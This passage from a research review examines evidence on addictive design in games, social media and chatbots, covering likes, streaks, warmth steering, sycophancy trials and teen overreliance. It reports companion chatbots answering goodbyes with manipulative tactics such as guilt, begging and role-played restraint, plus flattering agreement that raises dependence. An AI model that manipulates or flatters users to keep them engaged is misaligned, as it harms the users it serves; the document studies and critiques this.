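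The same is true of their experiment. They had 176 people post amusing pictures on an imitation social media site for 25 minutes, and gave each post 0–9 likes in one half of the session and 10–19 in the other. People took about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. Both ranges contain ten equally likely numbers, so the likes were equally unpredictable in both halves. The result shows that people post faster when they get more likes, but not whether they post faster when likes are less predictable.

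Adolescents might respond more strongly than adults. da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, applied the same kind of model to Instagram posts by 7,718 people with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 in their thirties. The model's learning rate measures how much each batch of likes changes the timing of the next post. It was 44% higher on average for the adolescents, but individuals differed so much that the standardized difference was only 0.08. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time.

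Da Silva Pinho and colleagues point out that a high learning rate makes adolescents quicker to post when they get likes, but also quicker to lose interest when they don't. Slot machine players keep playing through long losing runs, which someone who adjusts quickly to disappointment should be less likely to do. The adolescents in the sample posted less often than the adults, about every 2.2 days compared with every 1.3.

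Adolescents seemed to mind losing likes more than adults did. In an experiment with 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40, da Silva Pinho and colleagues cut the likes for each post from around 30 to between 6 and 18. The younger group's mood worsened by about 6 points and the older group's by about 3, but the cut did not slow the younger group's posting any more than the older group's. Unpredictable feedback could therefore upset adolescents without making them use a product more, which would be a concern largely separate from how slot machines keep people playing.

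A newer study casts doubt on how much rewards of any kind explain the heaviest use. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that a model combining reward learning with habit fitted their posting better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Habit here means posting at one's usual pace regardless of likes. Relying more on habit was weakly linked to posting more often, and relying more on rewards was weakly linked to being younger. None of the model's measures of reward learning or habit was significantly related to well-being. Turner and colleagues suggest that intermittent rewards may help form habits, but they did not test this. If they are right, unpredictability could matter while someone is getting used to a product but have little effect a year later.

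The slot-machine argument also fits likes better than it fits chatbot replies. A post may get no response, or unexpectedly get a lot of approval from people whose opinion matters to the poster, while a chatbot replies every time, within seconds. So even if someone showed that unpredictable likes keep people on Instagram, the effect of unpredictable replies would probably be smaller.

### An experiment on unpredictability

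To test the disputed premise, researchers would have to change how predictable the replies are without changing how good they are on average. They could have people rate a large number of replies from 0 to 10, then randomly assign users to one of two chatbots. One would give only replies rated about 6, while the other would give equal numbers of 3s and 9s in random order, so both would average about 6. The main outcome would be how many users came back over the following month.

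Equal ratings don't guarantee equal value, however. Chai found that avoiding bad replies did more for conversation length than finding excellent ones, so a 3 may put people off more than a 9 attracts them. The uneven chatbot could then lose users even if uncertainty itself had some appeal. A third group would help separate the two effects. These users would also get 3s and 9s in equal numbers, but would know in advance which was coming, for instance because the app told them that a weaker model answered on alternate days. Any difference between this group and the uneven group would be much easier to attribute to unpredictability, since both would get the same mix of good and bad replies. The researchers would have to check that people didn't save their important questions for the better days.

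The effect might be small, so the groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retention from 40% to 42%, a study needs about 9,500 users in each group. Most university laboratories could not recruit that many, but a chatbot company easily could, and Chai's A/B tests used groups of about that size. Researchers could not tell from return visits alone whether the additional use was harmful, so they should also ask users whether they had tried to cut down and failed. Starting with adults would be sensible, because the experiment is designed to make a product harder to leave.

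## Stopping points, streaks and messages that delay leaving

Researchers suspect that unpredictable rewards weaken players' control over their play, but they also suspect several features that are entirely predictable. A girl may open a game because she knows she will otherwise lose her 60-day streak at midnight.

### Five features that make games hard to leave

Many activities have natural stopping points, such as the end of a level or a chapter. Endless play removes them. Large online role-playing games have no endpoint, as King (2009) points out in *The conceptualisation, status and measurement of technology-based gaming behaviour and its correlates*. King, Delfabbro and Griffiths (2010), in *The Role of Structural Characteristics in Problem Video Game Playing*, describe a survey of 540 players of the online game *EverQuest*. The players enjoyed being able to play indefinitely, but disliked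 making so little progress when they played infrequently.

Daily tasks give a reward once a day, and a streak counts the days in a row on which someone has played. Suppose a game pays one coin on the first day of a streak, two on the second and so on, and starts again at one after a missed day. If a player misses a single day after a streak of s days, then over the 30 days that begin with the missed one:

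coins lost = 30 × (s + 1)

The price of a day off rises with the length of the streak, from 90 coins after two days to 930 after 30 days. But daily tasks can also create a stopping point, because a player who has finished them has less to gain by playing more that day.

Time-limited events offer an item or a contest for a few days only, so a pupil can't put them off until after her exams.

Sunk progress is the time, effort or money that a player has already put into a character or collection. It is gone whether or not the player continues, so in principle it shouldn't affect the decision. But a strong character makes future play more fun, so staying for its sake isn't always a mistake. One test is whether the player would take up the game today if given the same character for free. Being able to save anywhere also makes it easier to stop for the night, because the player loses little progress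 by leaving.

Players feel obliged to stay when leaving would hurt their teammates. If one of five players drops out of a 40-minute match, the other four must finish it short-handed. The *EverQuest* players most often gave social reasons for enjoying the game, and the 38 players King interviewed described a sense of belonging and status. A school football team creates obligations too, but practice ends at a set time, while in a game without stopping points a teammate may always want another match.

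### From 24 features to four categories

The best-known early list is *Video Game Structural Characteristics* (2010), also by King, Delfabbro and Griffiths. It groups 24 features into five categories: social features, manipulation and control, narrative and identity, reward and punishment, and presentation. These categories describe parts of a game, not how each part might affect a player.

Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues (2023), in *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, instead sort features by psychological mechanism. They distinguish habit, in which people repeat what has paid off before without considering the consequences afresh, from planning, in which people compare the likely results of playing with those of doing something else. Both can go wrong. For games they list nine features in four categories:

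| Category | Features in games | How they might weaken control |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement schedules | Loot boxes, randomly generated content, surprises | Play becomes a habit |
| Overvalued outcomes | Role playing, realistic graphics, achievements | Playing seems worth more than the alternatives |
| Partly fulfilled goals | Game rewards, in-game purchases | Reaching one goal reveals the next |
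| Cognitive biases | A world that continues without the player | The player overestimates the cost of being away |

Two further categories, personalized triggers and features that interfere with deliberation, contain examples from shopping and streaming but none from games, even though the text mentions countdown offers in games as a way to hurry people into decisions. Streaks and daily tasks do not appear by name.

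Researchers have tested hardly any of these claims one feature at a time. In 2010, King and colleagues complained that the field lacked experiments and studies that followed players over time. King, Delfabbro and Griffiths (2011) then asked 421 players about their games' features and their problem play, but in a single online questionnaire. In *Understanding the interplay between video game design features and dysregulated gaming patterns*, Flayelle, Andronicos and colleagues (2025) still find that most studies are one-off surveys of small groups of volunteers, who may have no trouble controlling their play.

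Players of massively multiplayer online games report more gaming problems than other players, but they also report more depression and social anxiety and lower self-esteem. These games may cause problems, or may attract people who already have them. They also tend to combine endless play, accumulated progress and teammates, so comparing them with other types of game can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

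Two recent checklists use a game's features to rate how addictive it is likely to be. The ratings could help researchers choose which games to study, but a high score is only a prediction until researchers show that players of high-scoring games go on to lose control of their gaming more often.

### Which feature, for whom and when

Researchers commonly propose collecting better data to work out how much each feature contributes to gaming problems. Flayelle and colleagues support collecting better data but think the plan wrongly assumes that a feature acts directly and in much the same way on everyone. Researchers who study other media gave up that assumption long ago. People choose media to meet particular needs, and their temperament, age and circumstances affect how strongly the media influence them. Leading models of addiction also describe an interaction, in which a person's vulnerabilities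 and ways of coping determine how rewarding an activity becomes and how well they can resist it.

They therefore want to replace the question of which features cause problems with "which, why, when, and for whom". The "why" concerns motives. A ranking system may matter most to someone who plays to achieve things, and an absorbing story to someone who plays to escape. The "when" concerns circumstances, since an offer that expires tonight may be harder to resist late in the evening, when self-control is low. The "for whom" concerns people who are, for example, lonely, impulsive or very young. The paper proposes testing these hypotheses by giving players different versions of the same game, asking them about their mood during ordinary days, and following adolescents for several years.

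The argument marks a change for King, one of the paper's four authors. The 2010 review defined structural characteristics as features that sustain play "irrespective of the individual's psychological, physiological or socioeconomic status".

If the newer view is right, a claim that streaks are addictive has to specify who is at risk and under what conditions. *Vitality structures in ‘addictive’ game design* puts "addictive" in quotation marks partly because good books and exercise can also hold people's attention. Longer sessions alone therefore don't justify calling a design addictive.

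But a feature can be harmful on average even if it affects only a few people, and a company that can't identify those people has to choose one design for everybody. Studies of who is affected are also expensive, because detecting a difference in a feature's effect between two equally large groups of players takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. So it makes sense to start with experiments that remove a feature for a random half of players. Flayelle and colleagues call that kind of thinking outdated, but they cite no such experiment for streaks, daily tasks or team obligations.

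### The same features in chatbots

Unlike a game with a final level, a conversation with a chatbot has no built-in end. The chatbot can always reply again, whereas a friend eventually gets tired or has to leave. How much this matters depends on what the user wants. A pupil who needs a French verb conjugated is finished when she has the answer, but a user writing a romance with a character can always begin another scene.

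Shen and colleagues analysed Reddit users' accounts of their own chatbot addiction. They suspect that the lack of stopping points keeps people in conversations longer than they intended. Some users described an urge to keep trying new story ideas. But only six posts pointed to the ability to run several chats at once, and the study had no comparison group of people who use the same endless chats without trouble.

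Many chatbots end their replies with a question, and some of these questions are necessary. Suppose a boy asks for a revision plan for his chemistry exam. Asking which topics he finds hardest helps, because the plan should depend on his answer. But if the chatbot has finished the plan and asks "Want to hear about the deadliest element?", it only prolongs the session. A reasonable test is whether the user's answer could improve the help they came for.

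The test handles some awkward cases better than a simple count of questions would. A tutor that asks the boy to work out the next step himself makes the session longer, but he came to learn chemistry and will probably learn more that way. An offer to put the plan into a calendar may be useful once, but not after every reply. Companion chatbots are harder to judge, because "How did the exam go?" is the kind of conversation the user wants. The clearest sign that the user wants to stop is a goodbye. After one, a further question needs a reason that the user would accept, such as checking that someone who has mentioned suicide is safe tonight.

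When chatbots message users first, the messages work more like a game's daily tasks and time-limited events, because they bring back people who have already left. Shen and Yoon found such messages in some companion apps. A requested reminder to take a pill at eight serves the user's purpose, but when an app sends an unrequested message saying that a character feels lonely, the app has created the reason to return.

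A chatbot's saved memories, like a character built up in a game, are valuable but make leaving harder, particularly if the user can't take them to another service. A chatbot that remembers a user's allergies and half-finished novel gives better help than one that doesn't, which is a good reason to stay with it. Shen and colleagues suggest that memory also makes users feel understood and encourages them to continue.

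When people tried to delete their Character.AI accounts, the company warned them that they would lose their characters and chats, along with "the love that we shared" and their memories together, according to Shen and colleagues. A company should warn people before it permanently deletes their data, and listing the characters and chats does that. The appeal to shared love adds no information about the data and can only make the decision more painful. One user objected to the word "we" and thought that children who read the notice would change their minds. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes the notice as an automatic pop-up, so it is part of the app's design rather than something a character wrote. Neither source reports how many people the notice dissuaded.

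The notice also resembles an obligation to teammates, except that no other player is waiting. Some people like having no other person involved. In three of the Reddit posts, users valued chatbots because they couldn't hurt or disappoint them.

### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how people leave conversations with chatbots, first measuring how often they say goodbye. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a well-being app, and with a companion from an earlier experiment. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and occurred in more than half of the longest ones.

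The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. The abstract calls these real farewells, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversation, and the goodbye came from a prepared list after only four exchanges. Two of the authors judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
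| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's main figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish. The most common tactic was to protest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

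The audit can't show whether training, developers' instructions or something else produced these replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps that used such tactics, although its published training labels had counted the last reply in every conversation as a failure. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those may have been designed to be possessive.

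Three experiments with a total of 3,458 American adults (the abstract gives 3,300) tested whether the tactics work. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The app then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages, average | Further time, average |
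|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The widely quoted "up to 14×" refers to the increase in messages sent after the most effective tactic, from an average of about a quarter of a message to three and a half. Time spent in the conversation rose about sixfold, which amounts to 82 seconds.

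By a rough calculation, this adds little to a day's use. Someone who has ten conversations a day, says goodbye in 23% of them and gets a manipulative reply to 37% of those goodbyes would spend about 70 extra seconds a day, even if every such reply worked as well as the best one in the experiment. That is far too little to explain heavy use. The effect could be larger for someone who gets drawn into another hour at midnight, which the experiment could not detect because of its ten-minute limit. It could be smaller for people who decide for themselves to leave, since the participants said goodbye because the app told them to.

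Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after Jessie hinted at one more thing. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which fits people typing a quick retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained the effect. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about behaviour because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but could not assign the feelings, which participants reported only after the conversation ended.

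Among 250 participants who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. Some reassured Jessie, and one offered to talk again after eight in the evening. A company that counted these messages as engagement would be including many from people who were trying to leave.

In a second experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much attachment. It made people more curious but no more likely to expect enjoyment. But fifteen minutes is very short compared with months of daily contact, after which guilt might well matter more.

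In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply, then said how they would react. Begging and physical restraint made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The hint did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Companies may therefore lose customers over the crudest tactics but not over the most effective one.

According to a later summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive manipulative intent. Users might then learn to ignore the hint after seeing it a few times. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because each participant had only one conversation and all of them were adults.

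## Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, since people who enjoy a game want to play it again. But when the companion chatbot Jessie hinted that there was one more thing to say, people stayed longer without being any more likely to expect enjoyment. A man may also open a chatbot every evening even though the conversations have bored him for weeks. If many users keep returning to conversations they don't enjoy, high engagement is poor evidence that they are getting something they value.

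### How researchers tell wanting from liking

The distinction is central to a 1993 theory of drug addiction, which its originators, Robinson and Berridge, review in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes part of the brain's dopamine system more reactive, and the change can last for years. Because that system drives wanting rather than pleasure, the urge for the drug grows even if the pleasure stays the same or fades. This would explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, which is puzzling if they take drugs mainly to avoid withdrawal. Most people who try a drug do not become addicted. The rate among those who try heroin is 25–40%.

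Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. They never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they reacted normally, for example by licking their lips, when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. In a human experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more often.

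Liking is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can ask people how much they enjoyed something. They often measure wanting by how much effort people make. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes an experiment in which heterosexual men rated beautiful male and female faces as equally attractive, but pressed keys more to keep the female faces on the screen. Researchers can also ask people how much they want something. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, volunteers rated how much they wanted and liked everyday items such as candles, and a drug that blocks opioid receptors lowered the wanting ratings.

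Each method has a weakness. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* points out that effort is itself behaviour, so it is of little use for explaining behaviour by wanting. Ratings capture only conscious desire, but the cocaine users seem to have wanted something without knowing it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* links wanting to the anticipation of a reward and liking to the moment when the outcome is known, so the timing of the measurement matters too. A good study of chatbots would therefore ask users how much they enjoyed each conversation, and separately record whether they came back when they were free not to, or what they would give up for another session.

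### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test so far in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They built versions of one chatbot whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and showed interest in getting to know the user.

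The researchers made these versions with a technique called steering. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, which pass through many layers before the model produces a word. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, to learn another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's numbers at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets how much of the vector to add, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. Steering is more complicated than a written instruction to be friendly, but it largely prevents users from talking the chatbot out of its assigned behavior, as they can with written instructions.

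The model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to one of five settings of λ, to discuss either their own lives or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other adults had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

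Participants in the main trial rated the chatbot after each conversation and answered questions about attachment once a week. The comparisons below are between the two warm settings and the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Stable |
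| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warmth |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warmth |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusted for the start |

Slightly more than half of the shrinking advantage came from people getting used to the cold versions, whose engagement ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Ratings for the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points between the first session and the twentieth, which does not mean that people came to dislike them. A company that collected ratings only after a first conversation would greatly overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth. OpenAI similarly blamed its flattering GPT-4o update on too much attention to short-term feedback.

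Warm versions also put people in a slightly better mood right after talking, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect must be very small, though warmth could still have harmed a minority.

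The topic of conversation sometimes mattered more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed their own lives relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, while warmth added only 2.7 points. Those who discussed their own lives also ended the month in marginally worse emotional health. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. This is some evidence that a chatbot's memory isn't what keeps people attached, at least over a month.

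### Whether sadness at parting is wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as early signs that wanting and liking come apart. To see how often this happened to individuals, they fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for sadness at the end of the week, which served as the measure of wanting:

| | Sadness rising | Sadness falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
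| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% who seemed to want the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. There was one extra case for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm version showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with a cold one. Most of the 23.0% would therefore probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The difference was larger between people who discussed their own lives with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one, with one extra case for every 11 people, which implies rates of roughly 27% and 18%.

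The 23.0% is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because participants were sorted only by the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point counts as a case. Overall, sadness rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two trends were independent, 0.682 × 0.411, or 28%, would be in this group. The actual share was lower because sadness and liking tended to move together. The difference between the warm and cold versions is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them, but it barely reached significance in a one-sided test.

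A bigger problem is that sadness may not measure wanting. People are often sad that something is over simply because they enjoyed it. Another weekly question, whether participants wished they could talk to the chatbot about problems between sessions, comes much closer to measuring wanting. The researchers combined it with a question about using the chatbot's information or advice to get the reliance score, which warmth raised by only 2.7 points.

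Ordinary friends are also sad to part, and the excitement of a new friendship fades even as the friends grow closer. A boy who cries on the last day of summer camp isn't addicted to camp. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that a deepening friendship brings mutual understanding and other benefits, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed and were no healthier at the end.

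That answer is reasonable but not decisive. Many harmless pleasures, such as a television series, leave people's health unchanged and make them a little sad when they end. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily routine that 93% said they had enjoyed. But the pay and the ending were the same for everyone, so they cannot explain why sadness rose faster with warmer versions.

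The closest thing to a measure of effort came at the end, when the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. In the main trial, 44% said goodbye. The rates were similar for warm and cold versions, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one. A goodbye may also be plain politeness, and someone who says it is not trying to keep the conversation going.

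### One conversation compared with a month of them

Kirk and colleagues compared the two trials to argue that repeated use matters. About 44% of people said goodbye after a month, compared with about 28% after one session, so the odds were twice as high. Both trials recruited from the same pool, but people were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Those who sign up for a month of daily conversations may already be fonder of chatbots, and that alone could produce the difference.

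Comparisons within each trial avoid this problem. After four weeks, people given warm versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than people given cold ones. After a single session, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. Repeated use seems to have strengthened the effect, but the trials also differed in when they questioned people. People in the main trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while those in the other trial answered a month after their only one. One warm conversation might have had a similar effect that wore off within the month. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one session or twenty and question everyone the same length of time after their last session.

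Even a perfect comparison of that kind would not show whether anyone lost control. Participants talked to the chatbot in scheduled sessions, so the trial could not reveal whether they would have stayed up late with it or tried to cut down and failed.

### Why a moderate dose had the largest effect

The effect of warmth did not simply grow with its strength. Engagement, attachment and desire for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. A curve with invented numbers shows the shape:

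effect = 6λ − 4λ² − 2λ³

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect compared with λ = 0 | −8 | −3.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |

The first term makes warmth appealing, and the other two reduce that appeal more as λ approaches 1. In this example, the two warm settings average 6.75 points above the two cold ones, but the best warm setting is only 1.75 points above the unsteered model. Published comparisons between warm and cold versions also partly reflect how little people enjoy a cold chatbot, so they overstate the effect of making an ordinary chatbot somewhat warmer.

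With drugs and gambling, larger doses usually produce stronger dependence. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very warm versions put people off, as almost-human robots do, by showing more emotion than users expect from a machine. The word "dose" may also mislead here, because a higher λ changes what the chatbot writes, while a larger dose of a drug is just more of the same substance. The natural counterpart of a drug dose is time spent with the chatbot, which the researchers did not vary within the main trial, so the curve gives no reason to think that moderate use is riskier than heavy use.

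The trial suggests that less affectionate chatbots are also a concern, not just extravagantly affectionate companions. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.28. A company that kept making its chatbot warmer as long as engagement rose would probably stop near the engagement peak, where attachment was also strongest. The peak's exact location is uncertain because the trial tested no values of λ between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

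### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already run a trial of similar length, with partly different results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open topics.

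Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialized less and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is only a correlation. The researchers did not assign people to long or short use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot longer. The range of use was also narrow. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

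The comparisons between randomly assigned groups look more reassuring. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those with the engaging voice were slightly less dependent and slightly less lonely than those who used text. But the engaging voice also made people use the chatbot longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If more time with the chatbot causes dependence, comparing people who spent equal time leaves out the harm an engaging voice would do by keeping them talking longer.

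Fang and colleagues also got a different result from the British trial on personal topics. They found slightly less dependence among people who discussed assigned personal questions, such as what they were most grateful for, than among those who could discuss anything. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found more reliance among people who discussed their own lives than among those who debated policy. Both findings may be correct, because the comparison groups differed. Few people rely on a chatbot to debate policy, but people who can choose any topic may bring it the problem that troubles them most, which they are less likely to raise when answering an assigned question about gratitude.

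Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole group in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

Warmth and sycophancy often occur together, though a chatbot can have either without the other. When Kirk and colleagues steered their model towards warmth, it also became much more sycophantic on a standard test, so some of the effects they attribute to relationship-seeking may come from the model agreeing with users.

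*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement more directly, in three experiments with 2,405 adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a version that took their side. Afterwards, they were more convinced than the other half that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. But they trusted the chatbot 8–9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

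The other half got a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. Some of the 13% may therefore reflect people's wish to avoid being scolded again. The title's word "dependence" is also stronger than the evidence. Participants had one conversation and rated how likely they were to return, which doesn't show that they would return or find it hard to stop.

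*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, longer study with a neutral comparison. It assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They spent as much time with others as people with the neutral version did, but were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

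These differences are small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. But the differences appeared after only 12 conversations. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it did so because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

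| Trial | Comparison | Attachment or wish to return | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Warm and cold | More sadness at parting, more desire for AI companionship | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Engaging voice and text | Slightly less dependence at equal time | Slightly less loneliness at equal time |
| Cheng and colleagues, one conversation | Agreeing and disapproving | More willing to use it again | Not compared |
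| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Agreeing and neutral | More inclined to ask it for advice | No difference in mood-related well-being, less satisfaction with social life |

In the trials of warmth and agreement, people were consistently drawn to chatbots with these traits, but the two longer trials found no lasting gain in well-being. The trials conflict on how the attraction changes over time. In the British trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went by, and the decline was greater with warmer versions. In the American trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more understood over time, especially by the sycophantic chatbot. One possible explanation is that the appeal of agreement lasts longer than that of displays of emotion. The difference may also arise because the studies used different models and asked the question at different times, once a week in one and after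 every conversation in the other. If feeling understood is part of liking, then liking and wanting rose together in the American trial, unlike in the British one.

### Longer use and younger users

Most habits take longer than a month to become a problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people who kept it up had less contact with other people. But the study did not assign people to use a companion, so those whose social lives were already shrinking may have been more likely to keep using one. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about who dropped out.

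The participants in all four trials were adults, with an average age of about 40 in the OpenAI and MIT trial and 38 in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Some evidence suggests that adolescents would respond more strongly. They reacted more to losing likes in the experiment by da Silva Pinho and colleagues, and younger adults in the British sample were more likely to have used AI for companionship. But in the OpenAI and MIT trial, older participants tended to finish more dependent. Age could therefore change the results in either direction, so only studies of adolescents can show how they would respond.

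## Evidence of dependence on chatbots among adolescents

Dependence on a chatbot means feeling unable to cut down on using it and being distressed without it. It is not an official diagnosis. To closely match gaming disorder, it would also have to seriously damage a person's life, normally over at least a year.

A hypothetical two-week chatbot outage shows how dependence differs from other patterns of use. A boy who chats with the bot every day for fun finds something else to do. A girl who has it draft her essays hands in worse ones, but she misses only the help. Another girl is sad to lose a character she has grown fond of over a year of writing stories together, but she sleeps well and sees her friends as usual. A fourth pupil, who has deleted and reinstalled the app three times, spends the two weeks anxious and looking for a substitute. Only this last pupil is clearly dependent. The girl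 with the essays may also have a problem, since she may not be learning to write, but it calls for a different remedy.

Most survey figures measure use rather than dependence. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, report that about a third of young people aged 4 to 17 use generative AI daily, and that nearly one in five adolescents use it for emotional support or mental health guidance. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, cite a large survey in which roughly three quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion. That figure depends on a broad definition of companion, which includes ChatGPT when someone uses it to talk about their day. None of these figures measures how many adolescents have tried to stop and failed.

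### What teenagers write about Character.AI

The most detailed accounts of teenagers losing control of their chatbot use come from Reddit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on 318 posts from 291 accounts on a forum about Character.AI, written between January 2023 and April 2025. The researchers searched for words such as "addicted", "obsessed" and "attached", used a language model to find posts whose writers appeared to be 13 to 17, and checked the results by hand. At the time of the posts, the app accepted users from the age of 13 in most countries. It began restricting open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

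They then compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, a widely used scheme from the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

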